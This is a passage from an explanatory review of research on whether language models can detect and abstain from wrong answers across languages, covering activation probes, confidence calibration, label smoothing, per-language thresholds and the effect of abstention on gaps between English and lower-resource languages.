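| 72B, no hint | 58.5% | 61.9% | 55.8% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| 72B, hint | 72.1% | 68.0% | 73.5% | 44.9% | 38.1% |

The largest gain was 24.5 points, for the small model in Vietnamese. In Lao, the same model's scores correspond to one correct answer out of 147 without the hint and three with it.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models register false premises internally but underuse this information when they answer. The probe results and the low scores without the hint are consistent with this conclusion, but the gains from the hint are weak evidence for it. Every question in the test had a false premise, so the hint was always correct and may have supplied information the model had not registered. The same hint might also lead a model to reject sound questions, which the test did not include.

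Judging by its results in Khmer and Lao, the small model probably can't read or write these languages well enough to explain what is wrong with a question, even after a warning. A system that uses a probe to decline such questions would avoid this problem, because it could show a standard message written by a fluent speaker.

### Right and wrong answers in five languages

Datta and colleagues labelled each question by whether the model answered it correctly in the language being tested, which is closer to what abstention requires. They tested Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Some questions covered capitals, countries and official languages, and others were multiple-choice exam questions in the sciences and humanities.

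They compared three kinds of detector. The first is a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that reads the activations in the final layer at the first token of the answer. The other two need only the model's answers. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question 20 more times, with more randomness, and checks how well the words of the original answer match those of the new answers. Semantic entropy groups the 20 answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups.

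The table shows averages over the four models for the questions about capitals. The probe figures are for the version that reads the output of the attention part of the layer, which combines information from different tokens.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC of probe trained in the same language | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
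| AUROC of probe trained in English only | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| AUROC of probe trained in all five languages | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| AUROC of SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Accuracy falls by 49 points from English to Bengali, while the AUROC of a probe trained in the language being tested falls by only 0.09. Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up because it is an easier task. A detector only has to choose between "right" and "wrong", while a model generating an answer has to choose among many thousands of tokens, including Urdu ones that were rare in its training data.

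The contrast is smaller when AUROC is measured from 0.5, the score expected from guessing, rather than from 0. By that measure, the probe loses 30% of its performance in Bengali, while the models lose 64% of their accuracy. On the multiple-choice exams, where guessing gives an accuracy of 25%, most of the contrast disappears. Between English and Bengali, accuracy above chance falls by 53% in the sciences and 59% in the humanities, while the probe's AUROC above chance falls by 48% and 54%, respectively.

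The marking also exaggerates the fall in accuracy shown in the table. Datta and colleagues hand-checked 50 of Llama 3.3 70B's answers about capitals in each language. Their automatic rule agreed with the human verdict on 90% of the English answers, but only 80% to 82% of those in the other languages. Outside English, most of the disagreements were correct answers that the rule marked wrong because of their spelling. In one case, the model and the reference both gave Kingstown but spelled it differently in Bengali. These marking errors may also lower the measured AUROC, since a detector gets no credit for recognising a correct answer with an unexpected spelling.

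Even with these corrections, the probes find a signal in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. But an AUROC of 0.71 is far from reliable, because a probe with this score ranks a wrong Bengali answer above a right one nearly three times out of ten.

The probes did better than the two sampling methods in every language, but the comparison favours them because only the probes were trained on labelled answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence read from a model's output beat activation probes in every model tested with more than 410 million parameters.

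Probes trained only on English performed barely above chance in the three South Asian languages, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56. Training on all five languages together restored most of the performance. Datta and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified example in which a probe reduces each activation to one number. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around +5, while in Urdu, wrong answers cluster around +10 and right ones around −10. A cut-off at zero separates right from wrong answers perfectly in both languages, but the sides are swapped, so a probe trained on English misclassifies every Urdu answer.

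In that example the English probe's AUROC in Urdu would be 0. The measured average is 0.52, close to chance, which suggests that whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers in English at the final layer has little to do with what distinguishes them in Urdu. Mean shifting would not fix this in a linear probe, because the ranking itself is poor.

### A probe trained in French

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, found much better transfer, also for a model's own right and wrong answers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on two sets of open-ended questions, MKQA and an adapted version of Global-MMLU. A GPT-4.1 model marked the answers, and agreed with native speakers on 90.3% of a sample. Their probe doesn't depend on a single layer. It first averages the activations *h*₁, *h*₂, … of all the layers,

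*h̄* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*_L *h*_L

and then computes *p* = σ(*v* · *h̄* + *b*). The weights *α* are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns them together with *v* and *b*.

They trained the probe on French and tested it on five other languages. The table shows how its AUROC differs from that of a probe trained on the test language, with both applied to the last token of the answer. The last column averages the other four.

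| Tested in | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, Global-MMLU | Llama 3.1, MKQA | Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.020 |
| English | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.040 |
| Polish | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.043 |
| Russian | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.045 |
| Japanese | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.085 |

On average, the loss grows with distance from French. It is smallest in Spanish, a close relative, and largest in Japanese, which is unrelated and has its own script. Kyriakou and colleagues report the same broad pattern when they train on each of the other languages. But the large average for Japanese depends on one result, Qwen3 on MKQA, where the AUROC dropped to 0.64. Without it, the average loss in Japanese would be 0.037, slightly less than in English. Distance seems to matter, but it doesn't predict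 the loss for a particular model and question set.

A probe trained in one language can also rank answers well in another but give poorly calibrated confidence scores. On the Japanese MKQA questions, the French-trained probe for Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.77, 0.03 below that of a Japanese-trained probe. But its confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 49 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the Japanese-trained probe. Llama 3.1 answered 14% of these questions correctly, so the error must be mostly overconfidence, and a confidence cut-off chosen in French would let through far too many wrong answers.

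Kyriakou and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six languages is low-resource. They expect transfer to be worse in languages with less training text, so their results may not hold for Bengali or Khmer.

### Why some probes transfer and others don't

The choice of layer probably explains much of this result. Datta and colleagues read the final layer just before the model writes the first token of its answer. Activations there largely determine the next token, and the tokens for Mertzon differ between English and Urdu. They chose this position because earlier work on hallucination detection had found no benefit in others, but the best layer within one language may not be the best for transfer between languages.

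Xiao and colleagues found that transfer worsened again in the last layers. Kyriakou and colleagues tested this by removing layers from their probe's average. Removing middle layers made the probe worse, while removing later ones sometimes improved its performance in new languages.

The labels also differ in whether they depend on language. "Google released ChatGPT" is false in every language, so a false-premise probe trained on English has to detect the same property in Khmer. But whether the model can name the capital of Irion County depends on the language of the question, so a probe for right and wrong answers in Urdu has to reflect what the model can recall in Urdu, which is harder to learn from English examples.

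Transfer also depends on the model. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors on six models' answers to the same 772 questions in English and Arabic. The detectors used summary measures such as how much the activations change from layer to layer and how probable each token was. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, a detector trained in English did as well on Arabic as one trained in Arabic; both had an AUROC of 0.78. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. For the other four models, it fell by 0.03 to 0.16. Transfer was better for models whose measurements overlapped more between the two languages, although each test used only 193 questions.

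Evidence from languages with very little training text is limited. In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) built a more elaborate detector that follows the activations through all the layers. On one dataset, its AUROC with Mistral-7B was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic. But Alvi and colleagues gave the model true and false answers translated from English instead of having it write its own, so they measured how well its activations reveal falsehoods in text it is given. Activations may reveal that a statement is false even when the model couldn't have recalled the fact, and they may fail to reveal errors in answers the model writes itself.

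The studies are therefore compatible. Languages with plenty of training text seem to share part of the signal in the middle layers. In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the final layer contains a signal, but a probe trained on English can't detect it there. None of these studies tests whether a probe trained on English in the middle layers could predict which questions a model will get wrong in those three languages.

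Until someone does, it is safer to include labelled examples from each language. Datta and colleagues used about 2,000 questions per language in each category, which is feasible for Bengali but harder for languages that lack good translation programs or people to check the results.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations but, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out, not that the model uses it to choose its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns that a probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the property it is meant to detect, such as how common a word is. The survey adds that later layers may not use the property even if it is present, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

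A probe meant to detect a model's ignorance may instead detect a property that accompanies it. Models know more about famous places than obscure ones, so a probe could predict errors fairly well just by recognising obscure names. Such a probe would still help an operator decide which answers to withhold, but its success would not show that the model represents its own ignorance. The probe would also fail on famous places that the model gets wrong in Bengali.

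An experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that models can leave available information unused. A model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, yet a linear probe on its final layer could still identify the right one 74% of the time. The models in the HealMed test almost never declined a medical question in any language. They may similarly have failed to act on internal signs that they did not know the answer, but nobody probed them.

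To test whether an internal signal affects a model's output, researchers have to change the signal and check the output. *Detection Without Correction* pushed the activations of seven models along the direction that a probe had linked to hallucination, and this corrected none of their false answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes the reverse experiment. Removing a planted error from a model's earlier working reduced how often a probe for such errors fired, from 96% to 100% of cases down to 32% to 39%, but accuracy did not rise proportionally.

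These results are less discouraging for abstention than they first appear, because a model only needs to express its uncertainty to decline a question. Correcting an answer requires the right fact, which changing the model's uncertainty can't supply if the model never learned it.

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found internal signals that affect whether a model expresses uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the puzzle rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the model should say that the pencil *might* be in the blue one, or that it doesn't know.

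Using a tool that splits activations into recurring patterns called features, they identified 20 that were more active when the model expressed uncertainty and that pushed it towards words such as "might". When they switched these features off in puzzles where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty, it stopped doing so, and the share of correct responses fell from 99% to 0%. Switching off 20 random features had almost no effect. In another version of the test, which allowed the answer "I don't know", the model wrongly committed to an answer in 82 of 300 puzzles. Tripling the activity of the 20 features changed 30 of those answers to "I don't know".

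The features that Mazzaccara and colleagues found with English puzzles also worked in other languages. Boosting them raised the share of correct responses to uncertain puzzles from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese. These tests used "might" rather than "I don't know".

This is the best evidence here that languages share a mechanism for expressing uncertainty and that the mechanism affects what the model writes. But it comes from one small model, and none of the languages is low-resource. The puzzles also contain all the relevant information, so the model only has to notice that a clue is missing, not that it has forgotten or never learned a fact such as the capital of a county. And because Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only where the model had been wrongly confident, they didn't measure how often boosting them would make the model abstain when it would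 have answered correctly.

Some methods of abstention don't require the model to use the signal. For example, a separate program can read a probe and withhold an answer. The operator needs access to the activations, though, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their closed models. Users of those models have to rely on the text and probabilities that the model returns, or on the model to decline on its own.

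## How well confidence matches accuracy across languages

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its output alone, without probes like those of Kyriakou and colleagues. In *MlingConf*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three methods.

The first uses the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N that the model gave to the *N* tokens of its answer:

confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

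For two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, this gives 60%. Taking the *N*th root stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The second method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. The third asks the model to state its confidence as a number or phrase. This needs only the model's text output, but some models give the same number for almost every question.

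A fourth signal is agreement among several answers to the same question. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that agreement and stated confidence both became more informative as models produced more samples, though producing more samples takes more computation.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *N* answers,

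ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b ÷ *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers in Bengali (the numbers are invented). In one bin, 40 answers have an average confidence of 90%, and 24 of them (60%) are right. In the other, 60 answers have an average confidence of 50%, and 27 (45%) are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points in the first bin and 5 in the second, so the ECE is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 points.

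A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful for abstention. The model in this example got 51 answers right, so it could have reached an ECE of zero by giving every answer 51% confidence, but those scores couldn't be used to choose which answers to withhold. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a million answers, about half of them correct. A score fixed at 50% had an ECE of 0.00 but an AUROC of only 0.50.

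### English compared with other languages

Xue and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics in five languages. The table shows averages across the three kinds of confidence and the four sets of questions.

| | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 23.0% | 29.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 41.1% |
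| Llama 3.1, AUROC | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1, ECE | 22.8% | 22.6% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 34.8% |

Confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well in every language, but it was usually further from the true accuracy in languages other than English. If that pattern held generally, giving each language its own confidence cut-off would solve most of the problem.

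On questions about a particular country's society, culture and geography, the models were most accurate, and their confidence most reliable, in that country's language rather than in English. Xue and colleagues therefore suggest identifying the country a question concerns and then prompting in its language.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. In this larger study too, confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less well outside English, with AUROC lower by 0.06 to 0.16 for every family. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the gap. A model that knows fewer answers gets a larger share of its correct ones by guessing, and its confidence can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

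The calibration gap varied much more between models. Qwen3's ECE was 12.1% in English and averaged 13.7% in the other languages, while Llama 3's was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the others. The 23.1% average is doubtful, however, because it doesn't fit the Brier scores that Zhou and colleagues also report. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Llama 3 averaged 0.23 outside English, about what it would have scored if its confidence had always equaled its average accuracy in each language. With confidence off by 23 points and an AUROC of only 0.64, it should have scored clearly worse.

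Llama 3's results in Yoruba show why ECE needs to be read alongside accuracy. Its ECE was 8.2% in Yoruba, far better than its 25.8% in German, but it answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Its confidence was suitably low, but with an AUROC of 0.58, it was of little help in choosing which answers to keep.

### Fine-tuning and label smoothing

Fine-tuning can raise a model's confidence in languages that the training examples don't include. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, using examples in high-resource languages. They then tested the models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using the same questions in 29 languages for one and 42 for the other.

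After training on one of the datasets, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the 42-language benchmark rose only from 43.1% to 44.0%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.3% to 7.3%. The worst case was Gemma 2 2B, whose ECE rose from 5.1% to 31.7%. In Yoruba, which was absent from the training examples, confidence increased but accuracy did not. Results on the 29-language benchmark were less uniform. All three models became more accurate on average, and Mistral 7B's ECE fell slightly.

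Huang and colleagues found overconfidence, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 was *under*confident outside English. The difference may come partly from how each team calculated confidence. Huang and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the answer options to add up to 100%. Zhou and colleagues, at least when comparing layers, used probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so any probability the model gave to other words lowered its measured confidence. The two teams also tested differently fine-tuned versions of Llama.

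Huang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence with label smoothing, which changes the target that training aims for. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the correct token a target probability of 1 and every other token 0. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct token. It keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training continues to raise the model's confidence even when the correct token is already its first choice. With *K* possible tokens and a smoothing rate *β*, label smoothing sets the targets to

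correct token: 1 − *β* + *β*/*K*

every other token: *β*/*K*

With four possible tokens and *β* = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct token and 2.5% for each of the others. The loss is now −Σ (target × log *p*) over all the tokens, and is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets. Raising the correct token's probability from 92.5% to 99% would therefore increase the loss. In practice *K* is the size of the vocabulary, so the correct token's target is just over 90%.

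A smoothing rate of 0.1 cut Gemma's ECE on the 42-language benchmark from 31.7% to 4.4%, and Llama's from 7.3% to 3.8%. It changed average accuracy on that benchmark by at most 0.3 points for any model. It also reduced overconfidence in Yoruba without any Yoruba examples, probably because the languages share most of the model's weights.

Label smoothing discourages high confidence in general and does not specifically make a model less confident in Yoruba than in English. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, studied decision models, which developers fine-tune to return a probability for each option in a choice. In one of their experiments, overconfidence was 1.1 points higher outside English than in English without smoothing, and 1.8 points higher with it. The difference between these gaps was within the noise between training runs. Label smoothing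 may therefore improve a model's overall calibration while leaving the gap between languages.

### The language of reasoning and prompting

Reasoning in English may narrow that gap. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu et al., 2026) compared nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages, using human-curated multiple-choice questions. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially, to about the level seen in high-resource languages. Token probabilities worked best for smaller models and stated confidence for larger ones.

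Alfarano and colleagues conclude that models mostly understand low-resource languages but become unreliable when writing in them. That fits the fairly small comprehension gap that da Silva and Eicher found. But reasoning in English might also help a model recall facts, as it did in Diskind and colleagues' experiments, so its benefit may not come only from avoiding writing in a low-resource language.

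Translating questions into English can raise a model's accuracy, but it doesn't always improve calibration. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tested this with two small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. For Urdu and Yoruba combined, translating a reading test raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 46% to 85% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.4% to 6.5%. On exam questions, its accuracy rose from 29% to 36%, but its ECE also rose, from 12.8% to 18.2%. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose on both tests.

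The language used to ask a model for its confidence can also affect calibration. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten open models answer questions in six languages, then asked them, in each of the six languages, whether each answer was true. Changing only the language of this second question shifted the ECE by up to 4 points. On two of the three question sets, AUROC was higher when the answer was in the language of the original question, but calibration was no better. An operator who chooses a confidence cut-off using English instructions should therefore recheck it after translating them.

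The grading method can also distort comparisons between languages. On exam questions, Yeom and colleagues found a 19.8-point accuracy gap between English and Hindi by checking the chosen options. An automated judge would have reduced the measured gap to 3.8 points because it marked so many wrong answers as correct.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

Operators who can run a model themselves can also read its confidence before the final layer. Zhou and colleagues converted each earlier layer's activations into token probabilities, using the same calculation as for the last layer, and recorded the probability that each layer gave to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the final layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 onwards in the 32-layer Llama 3. Zhou and colleagues suspect that English-centred training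 adapts the last layers to English.

They used this in a method called LACE. For each language, it averages the probabilities from all layers that are better calibrated than the last layer. They chose the layers using one set of questions and tested them on another. The table shows results on the exam questions, averaged over the languages.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3, ECE | Llama 3, AUROC | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
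|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| One layer for all languages | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| LACE: layers chosen for each language | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE with further correction for each language | 3.1% | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

Earlier layers improved both calibration and ranking for Llama 3, but only calibration for Aya, a model built for many languages. The further correction in the last row fits a separate curve from confidence to accuracy for each language. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison corrects the final layer with a single curve for all languages, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the final layer also had a separate curve for each language.

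The benefit was smaller when Llama 3 had to write its answers. On open-ended factual questions, LACE reduced the average ECE outside English from 25.7% to 21.1%, but raised it in English from 15.5% to 18.2%. LACE also needs labelled questions in each language.

### Whether readers heed a hedge

A system can express low confidence in words instead of withholding the answer, but this helps only if the reader becomes more cautious. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer.

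Participants relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Hedged replies also deterred participants less in Japanese than in English. Hedging is common in Japanese, so readers may take "I think" as politeness rather than a warning.

Models follow the same custom. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty or uncertainty, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak. Japanese users are more likely to ignore a hedge, so counting hedges would overstate how well they are protected.

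Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk to users by multiplying how often people relied on confident wording by how often confidently worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this came to 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough, because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from multiple-choice exams. None of the languages studied is low-resource, so how Bengali or Yoruba speakers read hedges such as "I think" is still unknown. Saying "I don't know" and giving no answer leaves less to interpretation than giving a hedged answer.

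### One threshold or several

Du and colleagues directly measured the effect of reusing an English confidence threshold in other languages. They tested 25 decision models with 26 to 57 billion parameters on 17 kinds of task in 14 languages. For each model, they found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the same questions in other languages. The table gives averages over the models, with changes from English in percentage points.

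| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Indonesian | −2.3 | −0.8 | 93.4% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Outside English, the models' confidence fell on average only about half as much as their accuracy. In Tamil, they accepted 80% of answers, compared with 85% in English, but the answers they accepted were wrong twice as often.

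The true difference is probably larger, because Du and colleagues used a language model to translate about a fifth of the non-English questions. In a separate check on two tests, models scored higher on such translations than on human translations of the same questions in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, the accuracy gap with English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 points with model translations.

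Setting a separate threshold for Tamil restored the accuracy of accepted answers to 95%, but coverage fell to 60%. Part of this loss is unavoidable with these confidence scores, because they also separated correct from incorrect answers less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.90 on the same questions in English.

A single threshold can work if the operator first calibrates the scores separately in each language. If confidence matches accuracy at every level from 90% up, a 90% threshold will accept answers that are right at least 90% of the time, whatever the language. One way to calibrate the scores is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each option by a constant before converting the scores to probabilities. With 500 labelled questions per language, Du and colleagues used it to reduce the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. The operator is still treating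 each language separately, because the same calibrated threshold corresponds to a different raw score in each.

Without such calibration, an English threshold is justified only if tests show the extra errors are acceptable, as they might be for German or Malay in this study. Tamil and Swahili need their own thresholds. The choice of model also matters, since the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost only 4.0. A threshold may also fail when the task changes, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

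Setting a threshold requires only a modest amount of labelled data. For a target of 95% accuracy, thresholds that Du and colleagues set with 50 questions per language gave 93.7% on new questions, and those set with 200 gave 94.7%. An operator who needs a guarantee rather than an average can fix a threshold in advance and then test it. If 59 accepted answers in a row are correct, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because a system with a true error rate of 5% would have a just under 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of getting all 59 right. At 60% coverage, this would take about 100 test questions.

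When a model does little better than guessing in a language, as Llama 3 does in Yoruba, any confidence threshold high enough for acceptable accuracy may make it decline to answer nearly every question.

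## What abstention can and cannot do to a gap between languages

Du and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language so that 95% of the accepted answers were right. Whether 95% is a sensible target depends on how the harm of a false answer compares with the benefit of a true one.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points, and declining scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

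*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*. Solving for *L* gives the penalty that makes *t* the right threshold:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, 3 points to 75%, and 9 points to 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 points, and so a threshold of 80%, to grade systems that search documents before answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that using a fixed penalty as a training reward commits the model to a single threshold.

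The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the Bengali questions where it is 80% confident. Under the 75% rule, it will answer those questions and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

If a mistake does the same harm in every language, the threshold is the same too. A well-calibrated model will then answer fewer questions in the languages where it is less accurate.

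### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the better choice, because some possible answer has at least a small chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way. Developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

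OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point, even a 0.05-point penalty for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

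In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy of stating the scoring in the question. They tried a simple procedure on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With no scoring stated, the procedure reduced false answers but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring stated and a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the procedure raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the procedure, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

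This experiment did not compare languages, but guessing produces more false answers in languages where a model knows less. A model that never abstains gives 20 false answers per 100 questions in a language where it is 80% accurate, and 60 in one where it is 40% accurate.

Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining alone makes some false answers likely. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Under-resourced languages probably have more facts that appear only once, and Gaber and colleagues found that a model learns little from an English text that it can use in Arabic. The theorem doesn't distinguish languages, so applying it to the gap between them is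 plausible but unproven.

OpenAI adds that recognising its limits can be easier for a weak model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, but one with some ability has to judge each answer. The models that Datta and colleagues tested could answer some questions in Bengali, so they face this harder task.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 English questions and 40 of 100 Bengali questions correctly. A detector withholds 70% of the wrong answers in each language, but also 15% of the right ones. The last row of the table shows a weaker Bengali detector, which withholds 50% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

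| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no abstention | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Bengali, no abstention | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| English, with detector | 68 | 6 | 26 | 8.1% |
| Bengali, equally good detector | 34 | 18 | 48 | 34.6% |
| Bengali, weaker detector | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |

With equally good detectors in both languages, Bengali speakers get 18 false answers per 100 questions instead of 60. The gap in error rates among the answers given shrinks from 40 points to 26.5, but the ratio of the Bengali error rate to the English one rises from 3 to 4.3. The model answers 74% of questions in English and 52% in Bengali.

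The ratio grows because the detector multiplies the odds of a wrong answer, meaning the number of wrong answers per right one, by the same factor in both languages. It keeps 30% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones, so the factor is 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35. The English odds fall from 0.25 to 0.09 and the Bengali odds from 1.5 to 0.53, which is still six times as high. When errors are rare, the error rate nearly equals the odds, so the ratio of error rates gets closer to 6 as the detector becomes more effective. Measured per question asked, however, the ratio stays at 3, because 18% of Bengali questions and 6% of English ones still get wrong answers.

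The gap almost disappears when measured by abstain accuracy, the share of decisions to answer or abstain that are right. Abstain accuracy rises from 80% to 82% in English and from 40% to 76% in Bengali. But most of the correct decisions in Bengali are abstentions. Bengali speakers still get half as many right answers as English speakers, and six fewer than before.

Abstention cannot give a model more right answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 40 of 100 in Bengali, a perfect detector of wrong answers would remove every false answer and leave those totals unchanged. The 40-point gap in accuracy would become a gap in coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

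The weaker detector is the more realistic case. Datta and colleagues' probes ranked answers less well in Bengali than in English. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* that researchers had tested most abstention methods only in English. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) tested classifiers that abstained on the 1% to 15% of texts with the least certain predictions. The gains were somewhat smaller in Hindi than in the higher-resource languages.

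With the weaker detector, half of the Bengali answers are wrong, and the gap with English is 41.9 points, wider than without abstention. Abstention still halves the number of false answers that Bengali speakers get, but a study that reported only the gap would count it as a failure.

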